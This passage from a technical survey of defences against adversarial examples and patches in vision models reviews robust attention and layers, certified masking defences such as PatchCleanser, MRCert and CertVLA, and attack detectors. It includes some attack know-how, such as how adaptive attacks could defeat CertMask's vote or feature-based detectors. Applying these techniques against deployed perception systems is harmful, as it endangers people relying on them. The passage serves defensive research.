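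One sign of masking is a single-step attack that beats a multi-step one. At 1/255, FGSM reduced the ordinary ViT's accuracy to 60.43% and PGD reduced it to 34.61%. With six iterations of ProAttention, accuracy was 76.01% under FGSM and 77.39% under PGD. PGD's step size of 2/255 may partly explain this reversal, because it is twice the allowed change and so every step moves pixels to one limit or the other. But PGD used the same step size on the ordinary network and was much stronger than FGSM there. At 8/255, PGD was clearly stronger than FGSM on the modified network too (28.94% against 48.23%), so masking is unlikely to explain all of the network's robustness.

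The effect of extra iterations fits both explanations. In simulations, the estimate changed little after two or three iterations, yet accuracy at 8/255 rose from 6.47% with three iterations to 33.40% with eight. Clean accuracy also fell, which suggests that the estimate was still changing in the real network, so the later iterations may have filtered better. They may also have made the gradients harder for PGD to use. Measuring the token residuals in a vision transformer under PGD would be a simple test of the first explanation. An attack that replaces the layer with ordinary attention when computing gradients would test the second.

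### Robust density estimates

An earlier family of robust transformers starts from a different view of attention. Han, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Robust Transformers using Robust Kernel Density Estimation*, treat the keys as data points and estimate how densely they lie around a query. A kernel density estimate does this by placing a small bump on each data point and averaging the bumps. With a bell-shaped bump, key kⱼ contributes

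exp(−‖q − kⱼ‖²/(2σ²))

at the query q, where σ sets the width of the bump. Expanding the square gives q·kⱼ/σ² plus terms that depend only on the lengths of q and kⱼ. If all keys have the same length, those terms are the same for every key and cancel when the weights are scaled to add up to 1. What remains is ordinary attention.

The average of the bumps is again a least-squares solution, this time in a space of functions, so a few unusual keys or values can distort it. Han and colleagues tried three replacements. The simplest, RKDE, uses a robust penalty such as Huber's and a single IRLS step to give unusual tokens less weight. SPKDE multiplies the ordinary density by a factor greater than 1 and finds the closest density that is still a weighted average of the same bumps. Since the weights must add up to 1, the new density cannot rise everywhere, and weight shifts from isolated tokens to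 crowded regions. Finding these weights means solving an optimisation problem in every attention layer, which takes so much computation that Han and colleagues left SPKDE out of their speed comparison.

The third replacement uses the median-of-means principle, which splits the data into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. Here the layer draws random blocks of tokens, finds the block with the median density at the query, and computes attention only within that block. The usual guarantee requires most blocks to be free of corruption, but in the text experiments each block was 80% as long as the whole sequence, so any corrupted token would appear in at least 55% of the blocks. The guarantee therefore does not apply, though the method can still work in practice.

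Han and colleagues used the new layers both during and after training, though they note that adding them only after training should be enough if the training data are clean. They trained small vision transformers with 5.7 million parameters on ImageNet and attacked them with changes of at most 1/255 per pixel. RVT in the table is an existing method that also modifies attention to make it more robust.

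| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ViT | 72.23% | 52.61% | 41.84% | 48.34% |
| RVT | 74.37% | 53.67% | 43.39% | 51.43% |
| RKDE with Huber penalty | 72.83% | 55.83% | 44.15% | 52.42% |
| SPKDE | 73.22% | 56.03% | 44.51% | 52.64% |
| Median-of-means | 71.94% | 55.76% | 43.78% | 49.38% |

The gains are small, and the attacks are eight times weaker than the usual 8/255. The gains are still easier to believe than ProAttention's much larger ones, partly because of the SPSA results. SPSA estimates the gradient using only the network's output scores on randomly changed copies of the image, so gradient masking hinders it less. SPKDE gained 4.3 points over the ordinary ViT under SPSA and 2.7 under PGD. If the layer only hindered gradients, one would expect the larger gain under PGD.

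The same layers helped more visibly with text, where the corruption was sparse. The test replaced selected words with "AAA" and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. The replacements raised perplexity from 34.3 to 74.6 for the ordinary transformer and from 34.7 to 52.1 for the one with median-of-means attention. Perplexity and image accuracy aren't comparable, but the contrast fits the objection about dense perturbations.

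Hou and colleagues calculate that RKDE takes (2 + 3K)N²D + 2KN³ operations for N tokens of dimension D and K iterations. For 196 tokens of dimension 64, one iteration of RKDE takes about 5.6 times as many operations as ordinary attention, while one iteration of ProAttention takes 1.5 times as many.

### Replacing the linear transformation

Attention is only one of the sums in a network. Most layers also multiply each input xᵢ by a learned weight aᵢ and add up the products. Hou, Torkamani and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Reprogramming for Representation Learning*, make this basic sum robust. With D inputs, the output z = Σ aᵢxᵢ is D times the mean of the products, so it minimises Σ (z/D − aᵢxᵢ)². They replace the square with the absolute value and minimise

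Σ |z/D − aᵢxᵢ|

by IRLS, which makes z/D approach the median of the products. Suppose five products are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 3.0. The ordinary output is their sum, 4.0. The robust output is five times the median, 1.5.

Replacing the sum in a linear layer with a robust estimate may give the wrong answer. Robust estimators assume that all the inliers measure the same quantity, and the products in a linear layer don't. For example, an edge detector might produce six products of 0 and two of 3 because the edge touches only two of its inputs. The ordinary sum is 6, while eight times the median is 0, so the robust version would miss the edge. The tokens in an attention layer fit this assumption better, since attention tends to select tokens with something in common, but they don't all estimate one value either.

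Hou and colleagues found that fully replacing the ordinary output with the robust one doesn't work well in practice, so they mix the two, with weight λ on the ordinary output and 1 − λ on the robust one. One version of the method fixes λ by hand and trains nothing, another trains only a separate λ for each layer, and a third trains the whole network for a few more passes through the data.

The version without training looks useful on a simple three-layer network for handwritten digits. With λ = 0.5, it raised accuracy from 2.6% to 50.0% under FGSM attacks that changed pixels by up to 0.1 of their range, but lowered clean accuracy from 90.8% to 84.1%. It works less well on deeper networks. The next table shows results for a ResNet18, a common convolutional network, with an eighth of its usual width, attacked with PGD on CIFAR-10.

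| Version | Clean | PGD 8/255 | PGD 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary layers (λ = 1) | 67.89% | 41.46% | 16.99% |
| No training, λ = 0.9 | 59.23% | 40.03% | 23.05% |
| No training, λ = 0.8 | 40.79% | 28.32% | 20.27% |
| No training, λ = 0.5 | 15.99% | 12.51% | 11.42% |
| Only λ trained | 69.08% | 44.09% | 24.94% |
| Whole network trained | 71.79% | 50.89% | 39.58% |

Without training, the robust layers did not improve accuracy at 8/255, and at λ = 0.4 accuracy fell to chance level for ten classes. Errors in each layer's output probably accumulate through the network. The ordinary network's 41.46% accuracy suggests that it had already undergone adversarial training, since ordinary training usually leaves almost no accuracy at this strength. The method's strongest results therefore come from combining robust layers with adversarial training.

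The tests on a ResNet18 with the whole network trained were more thorough than those in either attention study. They included AutoAttack and C&W, Carlini and Wagner's attack, which optimises a different measure of error from the usual one. In the table, PGD-AT is ordinary adversarial training, and AWP and DYNAT are the two strongest competing methods.

| Defence | Clean | PGD | C&W | AutoAttack | SPSA |
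|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 80.90% | 44.35% | 46.72% | 42.14% | 62.92% |
| AWP | 81.20% | 51.60% | 48.00% | 46.90% | 61.37% |
| DYNAT | 82.34% | 52.25% | 52.19% | 45.10% | 67.97% |
| Robustness Reprogramming | 80.43% | 57.23% | 64.07% | 52.60% | 67.56% |

Its lead over the best rival was 5.0 points under PGD, 11.9 under C&W and 5.7 under AutoAttack, but it had no lead under SPSA. This pattern is consistent with some gradient masking, but it is weak evidence because SPSA was the mildest of the four attacks against every defence and may not have separated the defences well. The lead also held under AutoAttack, which includes Square Attack, a method that doesn't use gradients.

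Hou and colleagues also attacked LeNet, a small convolutional network, by changing pixels in images of digits by up to 0.3, and measured how much its features changed. In the ordinary network, the largest change to any feature grew from 1.56 after the first layer to 3.34 after the fourth. With robust layers, it fell from 1.19 to 0.57. A working filter should reduce the changes in this way, but they would also be small if the attack had failed to find harmful directions.

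Randomised smoothing provides evidence of robustness that cannot be due to masking. It classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and takes a majority vote. A sufficiently clear majority proves that no change below a certain size can alter the result, whatever attack produced it. Hou and colleagues report that networks with robust layers had clearly better certificates than ordinary ones. The smoothed networks therefore tolerate the added noise better, but the certificates don't confirm the accuracies measured without smoothing.

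### Keeping the robust directions

The mildest intervention, *Robust Feature Inference* (Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2023), leaves every average in place and changes only the last layer. It filters directions in feature space instead of tokens. The method aims to make the classifier rely on directions along which clean images differ, and ignore those along which they hardly vary but a small push changes the score.

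Their method runs the training images through the finished network and computes the covariance matrix of the last features before the class scores. Its eigenvectors uᵢ are perpendicular directions, and its eigenvalues, here written sᵢ, give the variance of the features along them. If b is the last layer's weight vector for a class, direction i gets the score

sᵢ(b·uᵢ)².

For each class, the method keeps the highest-scoring directions and then projects the last layer's weights onto all the directions it has kept. This happens once, before deployment. The network needs no retraining and classifies images as fast as before.

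Suppose a class has three directions with variances 10, 4 and 0.1, and the weights along them are 0.5, 1 and 3. Their scores (variance times squared weight) are 2.5, 4 and 0.9, so a method that keeps two directions drops the third. With all three directions, an attacker who can move the features by a distance of 1 can change the class score by up to √(0.5² + 1² + 3²) ≈ 3.2. Dropping the third reduces this limit to √(0.5² + 1²) ≈ 1.1. The dropped direction accounted for only 0.9 of the total variance of 7.4 in the class score, so most of the useful information remains.

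Singh and colleagues derive their choice of directions from a lower bound on robustness. The derivation assumes that the correct answer equals the network's output plus independent noise, and that a small change to the image moves the features by at most a constant times the size of that change. Neither assumption holds exactly for a real classifier, and the constant can be very large for a network without adversarial training.

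The method was tested on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a smaller version of ImageNet, with models that included leading adversarially trained ones from RobustBench. The reported gains were consistent under adaptive attacks and under attacks transferred from other models. Gradient masking is less of a concern than with the iterative layers, because the modified network differs from the original only in the parameter values of its last layer.

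Unlike the other filters, Robust Feature Inference does not check the image it is classifying for outliers. The spectral filter from robust statistics treats unexpectedly large variance in a direction as a sign of corruption. Robust Feature Inference instead measures variance on training images assumed to be clean, keeps the directions where it is large, and projects the features of every input onto them. It therefore adds no protection against an attacker who moves the features along one of those directions.

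## Masking image regions to remove adversarial patches

Robust averaging reduces a patch's influence but may not eliminate it. Masking methods delete a region of the image or feature map and classify the rest. If the deleted region contains the whole patch, the attacker can't influence that prediction. Because the defender doesn't know where the patch is, most of these methods try many masks and combine the predictions by a fixed rule, and some of these rules come with a proof.

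### PatchGuard and the block with the most evidence

The method in *PatchGuard* uses BagNet, the network with small windows, in which a 32-pixel patch reaches at most a block of 6 × 6 features. Each feature gives every class a score, called class evidence, and an ordinary network adds up the evidence over all positions. An attacker who controls only 36 of 676 features usually needs abnormally large values to win that sum. PatchGuard's aggregation rule, robust masking, removes such values in four steps:

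1. Set all negative evidence to zero.
2. For each class, slide a 6 × 6 window over the feature map and find the block with the most evidence for that class.
3. Remove that block and add up the remaining evidence.
4. Output the class with the largest remaining sum.

Suppose each of six features in a row gives 3 points to "dog" and 1 to "cat", so "dog" wins by 18 to 6. An attacker who controls the third and fourth features changes each one's scores to 0 for "dog" and 100 for "cat", and "cat" now wins the plain sum by 204 to 12. Robust masking with a window two features wide removes the two 100s from the "cat" total, which leaves 4, and two of the four remaining 3s from the "dog" total, which leaves 6, so "dog" wins.

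Smaller values don't help the attacker either. For a wrong class, let t be the evidence outside the attacker's block, e the evidence the attacker puts inside it, and e′ the evidence in the block that the defence removes. The final score is t + e − e′. Because the defence removes the block with the most evidence, e′ is at least e, so the score is at most t, which is 4 in the example.

The defence's first step keeps evidence from falling below zero, so the most an attacker can do against the true class is set the evidence in the patched block to zero. The defence then also removes the remaining block with the most evidence for that class. If the true class still wins for every possible position of the patched block, no patch of the assumed size can change the answer.

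Certified accuracy is the share of test images with both a correct label and such a proof. For a patch covering 2% of the pixels, it was 86.7% on ImageNette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, but only 26.0% on ImageNet itself. The small windows reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet to 54.6%.

### PatchCleanser's two rounds

PatchCleanser masks pixels instead of features, so it works with any image classifier, including one with large windows. It needs a covering set of masks, in which at least one mask hides the whole patch wherever the attacker puts it. Square masks m pixels wide, moved in steps of s pixels, cover any patch up to m − s + 1 pixels wide, as long as the masks reach the edges of the image.

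For a 32-pixel patch in a 224-pixel image, masks 64 pixels wide and 33 pixels apart are enough. Six positions in each direction give 36 masks. Each hides about 8% of the image, four times the area of the patch. The method then works as follows:

1. Classify the image under each of the 36 masks. If all the labels agree, output that label.
2. Otherwise, call the most frequent label the majority, and call every mask that gives a different label a disagreer.
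3. Keep each disagreer's mask in place in turn and add every mask in the set as a second mask. If all these two-mask images get the disagreer's label, output that label.
4. If no disagreer passes this test, output the majority label.

Suppose a patch on a stop sign makes the classifier label 34 of 36 masked images as a speed limit sign, one as "stop" and one as "yield". The mask that gives "stop" hides the patch. If the classifier still gives "stop" whichever second mask is added, the method accepts that label. The mask that gives "yield" leaves part of the patch visible. The method rejects "yield" because one of the second masks hides the whole patch and changes the label to "stop". It therefore outputs "stop" despite the 34 speed limit labels.

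The proof requires the classifier to give the clean image its correct label, y, under every pair of masks. A pair can contain the same mask twice, so this includes single masks. Let an attacker add a patch, and let M be a mask that hides it. Under M, the attacked and clean images are identical, with or without a second mask.

- M gives the label y in the first round. So if all 36 labels agree, they agree on y.
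- A disagreer with a wrong label always fails the second round. One of its second masks is M, which hides the patch, so that two-mask image gets the label y.
- If y is the majority label, all the disagreers have wrong labels and fail, so the method outputs y in step 4.
- If the majority label is wrong, M is itself a disagreer with the label y. Adding any second mask gives a clean two-mask image, which also gets the label y, so M passes. No wrong label can pass before it.

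The output is therefore y whatever the patch contains, even if the attacker knows the masks and the rule.

Checking the condition takes 36 single-mask images and 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 distinct two-mask images, or 666 classifications. When the defense is running, an image takes 36 classifications if all its single-mask versions get the same label. The stop sign takes at most 106, because two of its single-mask versions get labels that differ from the majority, and each of those needs up to 35 more classifications.

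With a vision transformer on ImageNet, *PatchCleanser* reports 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the image. Most of the gain over PatchGuard comes from no longer restricting the classifier to small windows of the image. The classifier still has to recognise the object with two regions of the image masked, which accounts for most of the gap between clean and certified accuracy.

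### Recovering the label or raising an alarm

PatchCleanser provides certified recovery, meaning that it outputs the correct label. Certified detection, which needs only one round of masks, is a weaker guarantee that the system either outputs the correct label or raises an alarm.

Xiang and Mittal's *PatchGuard++* (2021) slides one mask over BagNet's feature map. It raises an alarm if any masked prediction differs from the unmasked one and has confidence above a threshold τ. An image is certified if every masked prediction on the clean image is correct with confidence above τ. When an attacker adds a patch, the mask that removes all the corrupted features still gives the correct label with the same confidence. If the unmasked prediction is wrong, it differs from this masked prediction and triggers the alarm.

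Lowering τ makes more masked predictions count, so more images qualify for a certificate but more clean images set off false alarms. On ImageNet with a 2% patch, lowering τ from 0.8 to 0.5 raised certified accuracy from 28.0% to 39.0% and reduced clean accuracy from 62.9% to 60.9%. At 0.3, certified accuracy was 45.4% and clean accuracy was 56.1%. The method is fast because the network computes its features once and repeats only the last step for each mask.

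An alarm is useful only if the system can respond safely. Xiang and Mittal suggest that a car could hand control back to the driver. But a fully driverless car has nobody to take over, and an attacker can trigger the alarm on purpose, as with any detector that rejects whole images.

### Can one round recover the label?

Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, claim to recover the label with a single round of masks. The masks overlap so that at least k of them cover any possible patch, with k = 6 in the main tests. If all the masked predictions agree, the method outputs that label. If they disagree, it outputs the label that appears exactly k times, if there is one, and otherwise the majority label. With a vision transformer on ImageNet and a patch covering 2% of the image, they report a certified accuracy of 75.5%, 13.4 points above PatchCleanser. Clean accuracy was 84.5%, compared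 with 84.8% for the unprotected network.

The 75.5% is probably not a valid figure for recovery. The paper's four theorems prove that the masks cover every patch often enough, but none proves that the vote returns the correct label. An attacker who knows the rule could defeat it. Suppose there are 60 masks, and the six that hide the patch give "stop". If the patch leaves one of the other 54 images at "stop" and changes the remaining 53 to "speed limit", "stop" appears seven times instead of six. The exact-count rule then no longer applies, and the majority label is "speed limit". It may be hard to control a real classifier this precisely, but a certificate has to cover the worst case.

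If the model classifies the clean image correctly under each mask alone, one round of masking guarantees that an attack cannot make all the masked predictions agree on a wrong label. This guarantee is certified detection, so the 75.5% may be more comparable with detection results than with PatchCleanser's 62.1%.

Against a 3% patch, certified accuracy fell from 78.6% at k = 1 to 74.0% at k = 6. This is consistent with a check that only requires every masked prediction to be correct, because more masks give the classifier more chances to fail. When Lyu and colleagues repeated the same masks six times instead of shifting them, certified accuracy was again 78.6%.

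CertMask's claimed speed advantage is also uncertain. Its number of classifications grows linearly with the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's grows quadratically, but CertMask uses smaller masks and needs many more of them. By the paper's formula, using 48-pixel masks to cover a 32-pixel patch six times requires 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks, whereas PatchCleanser needs 666 classifications to certify an image with 36 masks. Lyu and colleagues report no running times.

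### Certifying the image that arrives

PatchCleanser's certificate depends on the clean image and its true label, which are known in testing but not in deployment. The 62.1% therefore estimates how often the system would withstand an attack, but does not show which of its answers in deployment are safe.

Running the two-mask check on the received image, with the unmasked prediction in place of the true label, fails whenever a patch has fooled the underlying classifier, as Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert*. If the patch has changed the unmasked prediction from "stop" to "speed limit", the mask that hides the patch restores "stop". The predictions then disagree, so the system cannot issue a certificate even if PatchCleanser recovers the correct label.

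MRCert uses up to four masks at once and treats clean and attacked images differently:

1. If every two-mask prediction matches the unmasked one, it returns that label. It adds a certificate if every three-mask prediction matches too.
2. Otherwise, it looks for a first mask whose prediction stays the same when any two further masks are added, and returns that label. It adds a certificate if, for some first mask, the prediction stays the same under any three further masks.
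3. If there is no such mask, it looks for a pair of masks whose prediction stays the same under any two more, and returns that label without a certificate. As a last resort, it returns the unmasked prediction.

A certificate here proves that no further change limited to one patch would alter the output. Replacing the attacker's patch with the original pixels is one such change, so the output must be the label that the system would have given the clean image. That label can still be wrong, since the classifier can make mistakes on clean images. The proof also assumes that the image received contains at most one patch of the stated size.

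Zhou and colleagues compared MRCert with PatchCURE, a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser, using the same kind of vision transformer. The table shows results on ImageNet for a patch 32 pixels wide, about 2% of the image. The other methods use different networks, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the masking rule.

| Method | What a certificate proves | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
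|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard | Correct label under attack | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.5 | Correct label or an alarm | 60.9% | 39.0% |
| PatchCleanser | Correct label under attack | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| CertMask | Recovery claimed; proof covers only mask placement | 84.5% | 75.5% |
| PatchCURE | Correct label under attack | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| MRCert, clean image received | Same label under attack, checked without the true label | 81.3% | 39.5% |
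| MRCert, certificate also survives an attack | The same, for the clean image and every patched version | 81.3% | 15.6% |

The figure in the last row is the most relevant for a system under attack, and it is low. It rises to 38.7% for patches 16 pixels wide.

Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 random ImageNet images with real patches. With 32-pixel patches, the unprotected classifier misclassified every image. PatchCURE recovered the correct label for 62.2% of the images but could not certify any of them as safe. MRCert recovered fewer labels, 49.0%, but certified 24.8% of the images.

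MRCert took 34 hours, or about 2.4 seconds per image, to certify the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set on a single graphics card. Zhou and colleagues cite 38 to 40 hours for PatchCleanser, though the two implementations differ too much to show which rule is faster. Either time is acceptable for a laboratory test, but MRCert's check has to run while the system is in use, and 2.4 seconds per image is far too slow for live video.

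### Covering masks for robot actions

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a short sequence of robot movements. PatchCleanser's rule requires identical labels, but two good movement sequences are rarely identical. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) replaces exact agreement with a tolerance, accepting the movements computed under one mask if no second mask changes them by more than a set amount.

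The tolerance differs for each pair of masks because hiding the gripper usually changes the movements more than hiding an empty corner. Lu and colleagues ran the robot model without attacks and measured how much each second mask changed the movements. For each pair, they multiplied the 95th percentile of these changes, Q, by a common factor τ to get the tolerance. If Q is 2% of the range of movement and τ is 1.5, the method allows a change of 3%.

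They set τ from a separate group of unattacked runs, so that a new unattacked run passes all its checks with probability at least 1 − α. The main tests used α = 0.5, which guarantees only that at least half of such runs pass. A smaller α would accept more runs but loosen the tolerance.

At least one second mask hides the patch, so any movement sequence the method accepts is within the tolerance of one that the model would have computed without seeing the patch. This holds for any patch content, even if the patch moves between decisions. To conclude that the robot completes its task, Lu and colleagues must also assume that every run made up of such movements succeeds.

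They tested four models under patch attacks on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. The certified column counts only runs in which the robot completed the task and every decision passed the check.

| Model | Completed with the defence | Completed and certified |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, retrained on masked images | 94.0% | 82.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| π0 | 83.5% | 61.75% |
| π0.5 | 90.75% | 76.5% |

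On a real robot arm, π0.5 completed a pick-and-place task in nine of ten trials without an attack and four of ten with a patch in view. With the defence it completed six, three of them with a certificate. The improvement from four to six could easily be due to chance, so the evidence for the defence comes almost entirely from simulation.

The number of model runs could be a problem for a moving robot. With a grid of 8 × 8 masks, one of the tested settings, a decision takes 65 runs if the first mask passes and up to 64 × 65 = 4,160 if every mask fails at its last check. Most decisions should take far fewer than the maximum because the method stops checking a mask at the first failure.

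### Finding the patch without a proof

A faster approach estimates where the patch is and removes only that part. *STRAP-ViT* (Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier methods of this kind. Jedi looks for regions with high entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the pixel values are, because optimised patches tend to look like noise. It then fills in those regions with an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct images. ODDR divides the image into segments, flags those whose features are statistical outliers, and removes detail from them.

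STRAP-ViT looks for outliers among the tokens of a vision transformer, before the first attention layer mixes them. It converts each token into a list of positive numbers p that add up to 1, using the same exponential formula that turns attention scores into weights. It compares p with q, the average of such lists for the same position in clean images. The distance between them is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

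JSD = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q), where H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ is the entropy.

If p equals q, the divergence is zero. For a token with only two entries, p = (0.9, 0.1) and q = (0.5, 0.5) give a divergence of 0.611 − ½(0.325 + 0.693) = 0.102 and a distance of 0.32. STRAP-ViT selects the tokens with the largest distances, usually two to eight of the 196, and shrinks or reshapes their values with a random combination of three operations. The randomness is meant to prevent an attacker from preparing a patch for one particular combination.

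STRAP-ViT runs the network once, without retraining, and adds little computation compared with a transformer layer. Accuracy on clean ImageNet images fell from 80.5% to 80.1%. A 40-pixel patch made with the method from *Adversarial Patch* reduced the unprotected network's accuracy to 3.6%, and STRAP-ViT restored it to 78.8%. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report 70.6% for Jedi and 74.3% for ODDR against the same attack.

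The same comparison lists PatchCleanser at 62.1%, but that is its certified accuracy against every possible 32-pixel patch, whereas STRAP-ViT's 78.8% is its accuracy under one attack. Local Gradients Smoothing, an older defence that smooths suspicious regions, scores 70.6%. *PatchGuard++* notes that researchers had already shown this defence to be vulnerable to an adaptive attacker, so its score in this test is weak evidence that it is secure.

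Chattopadhyay and colleagues tried their own adaptive attack. They limited the patch's distance from the clean data to the largest distance found among clean tokens, and optimised the patch to survive the random operations. They report that accuracy fell by at most 15% from the clean baseline, compared with 2 to 3% under the standard attacks. A stronger adaptive attack might well reduce accuracy further, as Tramèr and colleagues found with other defences.

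Some of the reported data are also unreliable. The results for attacks with two, three and four patches are identical to those for a different, single-patch attack, and one accuracy is 100.3%. The multi-patch results are also hard to reconcile with the claim that changing half of the patch is enough. Four tokens cover at most 1,024 pixels, less than a third of the area of two 40×40-pixel patches. The method may have changed more than four tokens, or changing half of the patch may not be necessary.

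Locating the patch is still attractive when there is time for only one or two network runs per frame. Its accuracy under the standard attacks justifies further testing but cannot replace a certificate.

### Patch size, several patches and hidden objects

All the certificates stop applying when the patch is larger than the designer assumed. Assuming a larger patch requires larger masks or more of them. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy with a vision transformer falls from 66.4% for a 1% patch to 59.0% for a 3% patch. A patch's size in the image also depends on its distance from the camera, as well as its physical size. A poster that appears 32 pixels wide at 20 metres appears 64 pixels wide at 10 metres, so the designer has to allow for the closest distance at which the model's answer still matters.

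A certificate for one patch also no longer holds if there is a second patch elsewhere in the image. PatchCleanser can handle two patches by using pairs of masks in each round, but the classifier must then be correct under every combination of one to four masks. With 36 masks, there are 66,711 such combinations, about a hundred times as many as for one patch. MRCert's certificates for attacked images use the same four-mask condition, which helps explain why so few images qualify. According to Zhou and colleagues, PatchCURE could not certify any 224-pixel images against two patches of 48 pixels or more.

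Masks can also hide the part of an object that identifies it. A dog is still recognisable with its tail hidden, but two speed limit signs may differ only in one digit. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena and Verma (2026) applied PatchCleanser to GTSRB, a standard collection of German traffic signs. With normally trained classifiers, certified accuracy was only 1.7% to 4.8%, because a single mask could hide the small symbol at the centre of the sign.

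Certified accuracy for a ResNet-50 rose from 4.8% to 60.0% when the classifier was trained on signs covered by random pairs of PatchCleanser's own masks, with masks over the centre chosen more often. The training did not change PatchCleanser's masks or decision rule, so its robustness proof still holds. Against real patches computed for each image, accuracy with the defence rose from 74.6% to 85.7%.

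This training teaches the classifier to use whatever remains visible, such as the edge of a digit. It cannot help when the mask hides everything that distinguishes one sign from another. In a street scene, a 64-pixel mask can completely hide a distant pedestrian, leaving the system no evidence for the right answer.

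## Detecting and rejecting corrupted inputs

When masking cannot recover the right answer, a system may still be able to detect that something is wrong with the image and withhold an answer. A detector computes a score for the whole image, or sometimes for a batch of images, and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

The detection rate is the share of attacked images that trigger an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean images that do. A stricter threshold raises both. Researchers often report the ROC-AUC, or AUC, the area under a curve that plots one rate against the other for every threshold. It equals the probability that the detector rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so random guessing gives 50%. These figures depend on the attack. A fixed attack targets only the vision model, while an adaptive attack is also designed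 to keep the detector's score on the clean side of the threshold.

### Distance from clean features

To change a label, an attack has to move the network's features, and it may move them to places where clean images rarely put them. The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a feature vector z is:

d(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)).

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the clean features for one class. With several classes, the detector uses the distance to the nearest one.

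Suppose two features each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) both lie 2.83 from the mean in ordinary distance, and no coordinate of either is more than two standard deviations from its mean. Their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 6.3. If the clean features are Gaussian, 5% of them have a Mahalanobis distance above 2.45. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate therefore accepts (2, 2) and rejects (2, −2), where one feature is high and the other low.

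The method does well against fixed attacks. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) fitted such a detector to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with a 5% false alarm rate. The detector caught 98% of ordinary PGD images. An alarm triggered by low confidence in the predicted class caught none of them, because PGD tends to produce wrong labels with high confidence.

### Change after compression

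An optimised perturbation may depend on fine detail that a mild change to the image destroys. Kantaros, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *VisionGuard*, classify each image before and after JPEG compression at a quality setting of 92, which removes little visible detail. They compare the two lists of class probabilities, p and q, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D(p, q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

Since D(p, q) and D(q, p) usually differ, the score is the smaller of the two. For a clean image, compression might change the probabilities of "stop" and "yield" from (0.95, 0.05) to (0.93, 0.07), which gives a score of 0.003. For an attacked image, a change from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.6, 0.4) gives a score of 0.55.

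VisionGuard needs one extra run of the classifier and no training. On handwritten digits, its AUC was 96.3% against one version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for very small changes. Against PGD, the AUC fell from 93.7% to 79.8% as the allowed change grew from 0.01 to 0.04 of the pixel range, probably because larger changes survive compression. These attacks were not adapted to the detector. Kantaros and colleagues did not study attackers who know the detector, apart from a preliminary test with randomised transformations.

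### Disagreement between tasks

Self-driving systems usually run several vision tasks on each camera image, and an attack may affect each task differently. *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception* (Klingner, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a network that estimates the distance to every pixel and labels it with a class, such as road or car. An object's outline should appear in the photograph and in both outputs. The detector compares the edges in each pair of these three and raises an alarm if at least two pairs match poorly.

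At a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector caught 71% of PGD-attacked images from the KITTI street dataset when the attack strength was 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, and 31% when it was 4. At a strength of 1 it caught 6%, barely more than the false-alarm rate. It caught more on Cityscapes, another street dataset (100%, 85% and 10%). At strength 8, Gaussian noise triggered the alarm on 96% of KITTI images and all Cityscapes images, while noise that turns scattered pixels black or white triggered it on only 12% of KITTI images and 65% of Cityscapes images. An alarm may therefore come from a noisy sensor instead of an attack.

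Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compare an object detector, which draws boxes, with a segmentation model, which outlines each object. A box and an outline match if they have the same label and overlap enough, for example by 50%. If the models find a and b objects, of which m match, the consistency score is

C = 2m/(a + b).

With 10 boxes, 8 outlines and 7 matches, C is 0.78. If an attack produces 30 boxes, only 4 of which match the 8 outlines, C falls to 0.21.

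Chen and colleagues tested 30 pairs of models on 1,000 street images from BDD100K, using PGD with 40 steps and a limit of 16/255, twice the usual strength. Each attack targeted one model in the pair. The AUC was above 85% for every pair and reached 99.9% for the best. Surprisingly, the best pairs combined models with similar designs. The attack carried over from one model to the other, but the two models detected different numbers and sizes of false objects.

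A consistency score for the whole image, C, can miss a small but dangerous error. Suppose the object detector and the segmentation model agree on ten objects, and an attack removes one of them, a pedestrian, from the detector's boxes only. C falls from 1 to 0.95, which is still above the average of 0.91 that Chen and colleagues measured on clean images for one pair of models. If the attack removes the pedestrian from both outputs, C stays at 1. Chen and colleagues mostly tested attacks that ruined the whole output. In a road test, the consistency check caught a printed stop sign that fooled the object detector at 20 and 25 metres but not the segmentation model. The sign's pattern was designed to fool only the object detector.

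### Attacks aimed at the detector

Detectors often achieve high accuracy against fixed attacks. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a small classifier that takes only 51 statistics of the image, such as its edge density. Its accuracy was 97.8% to 99.75% when it was trained and tested on the same attacks, and 86.2% to 99.6% when the test attacks were new. An attacker who knows the 51 statistics could include them in the attack's objective.

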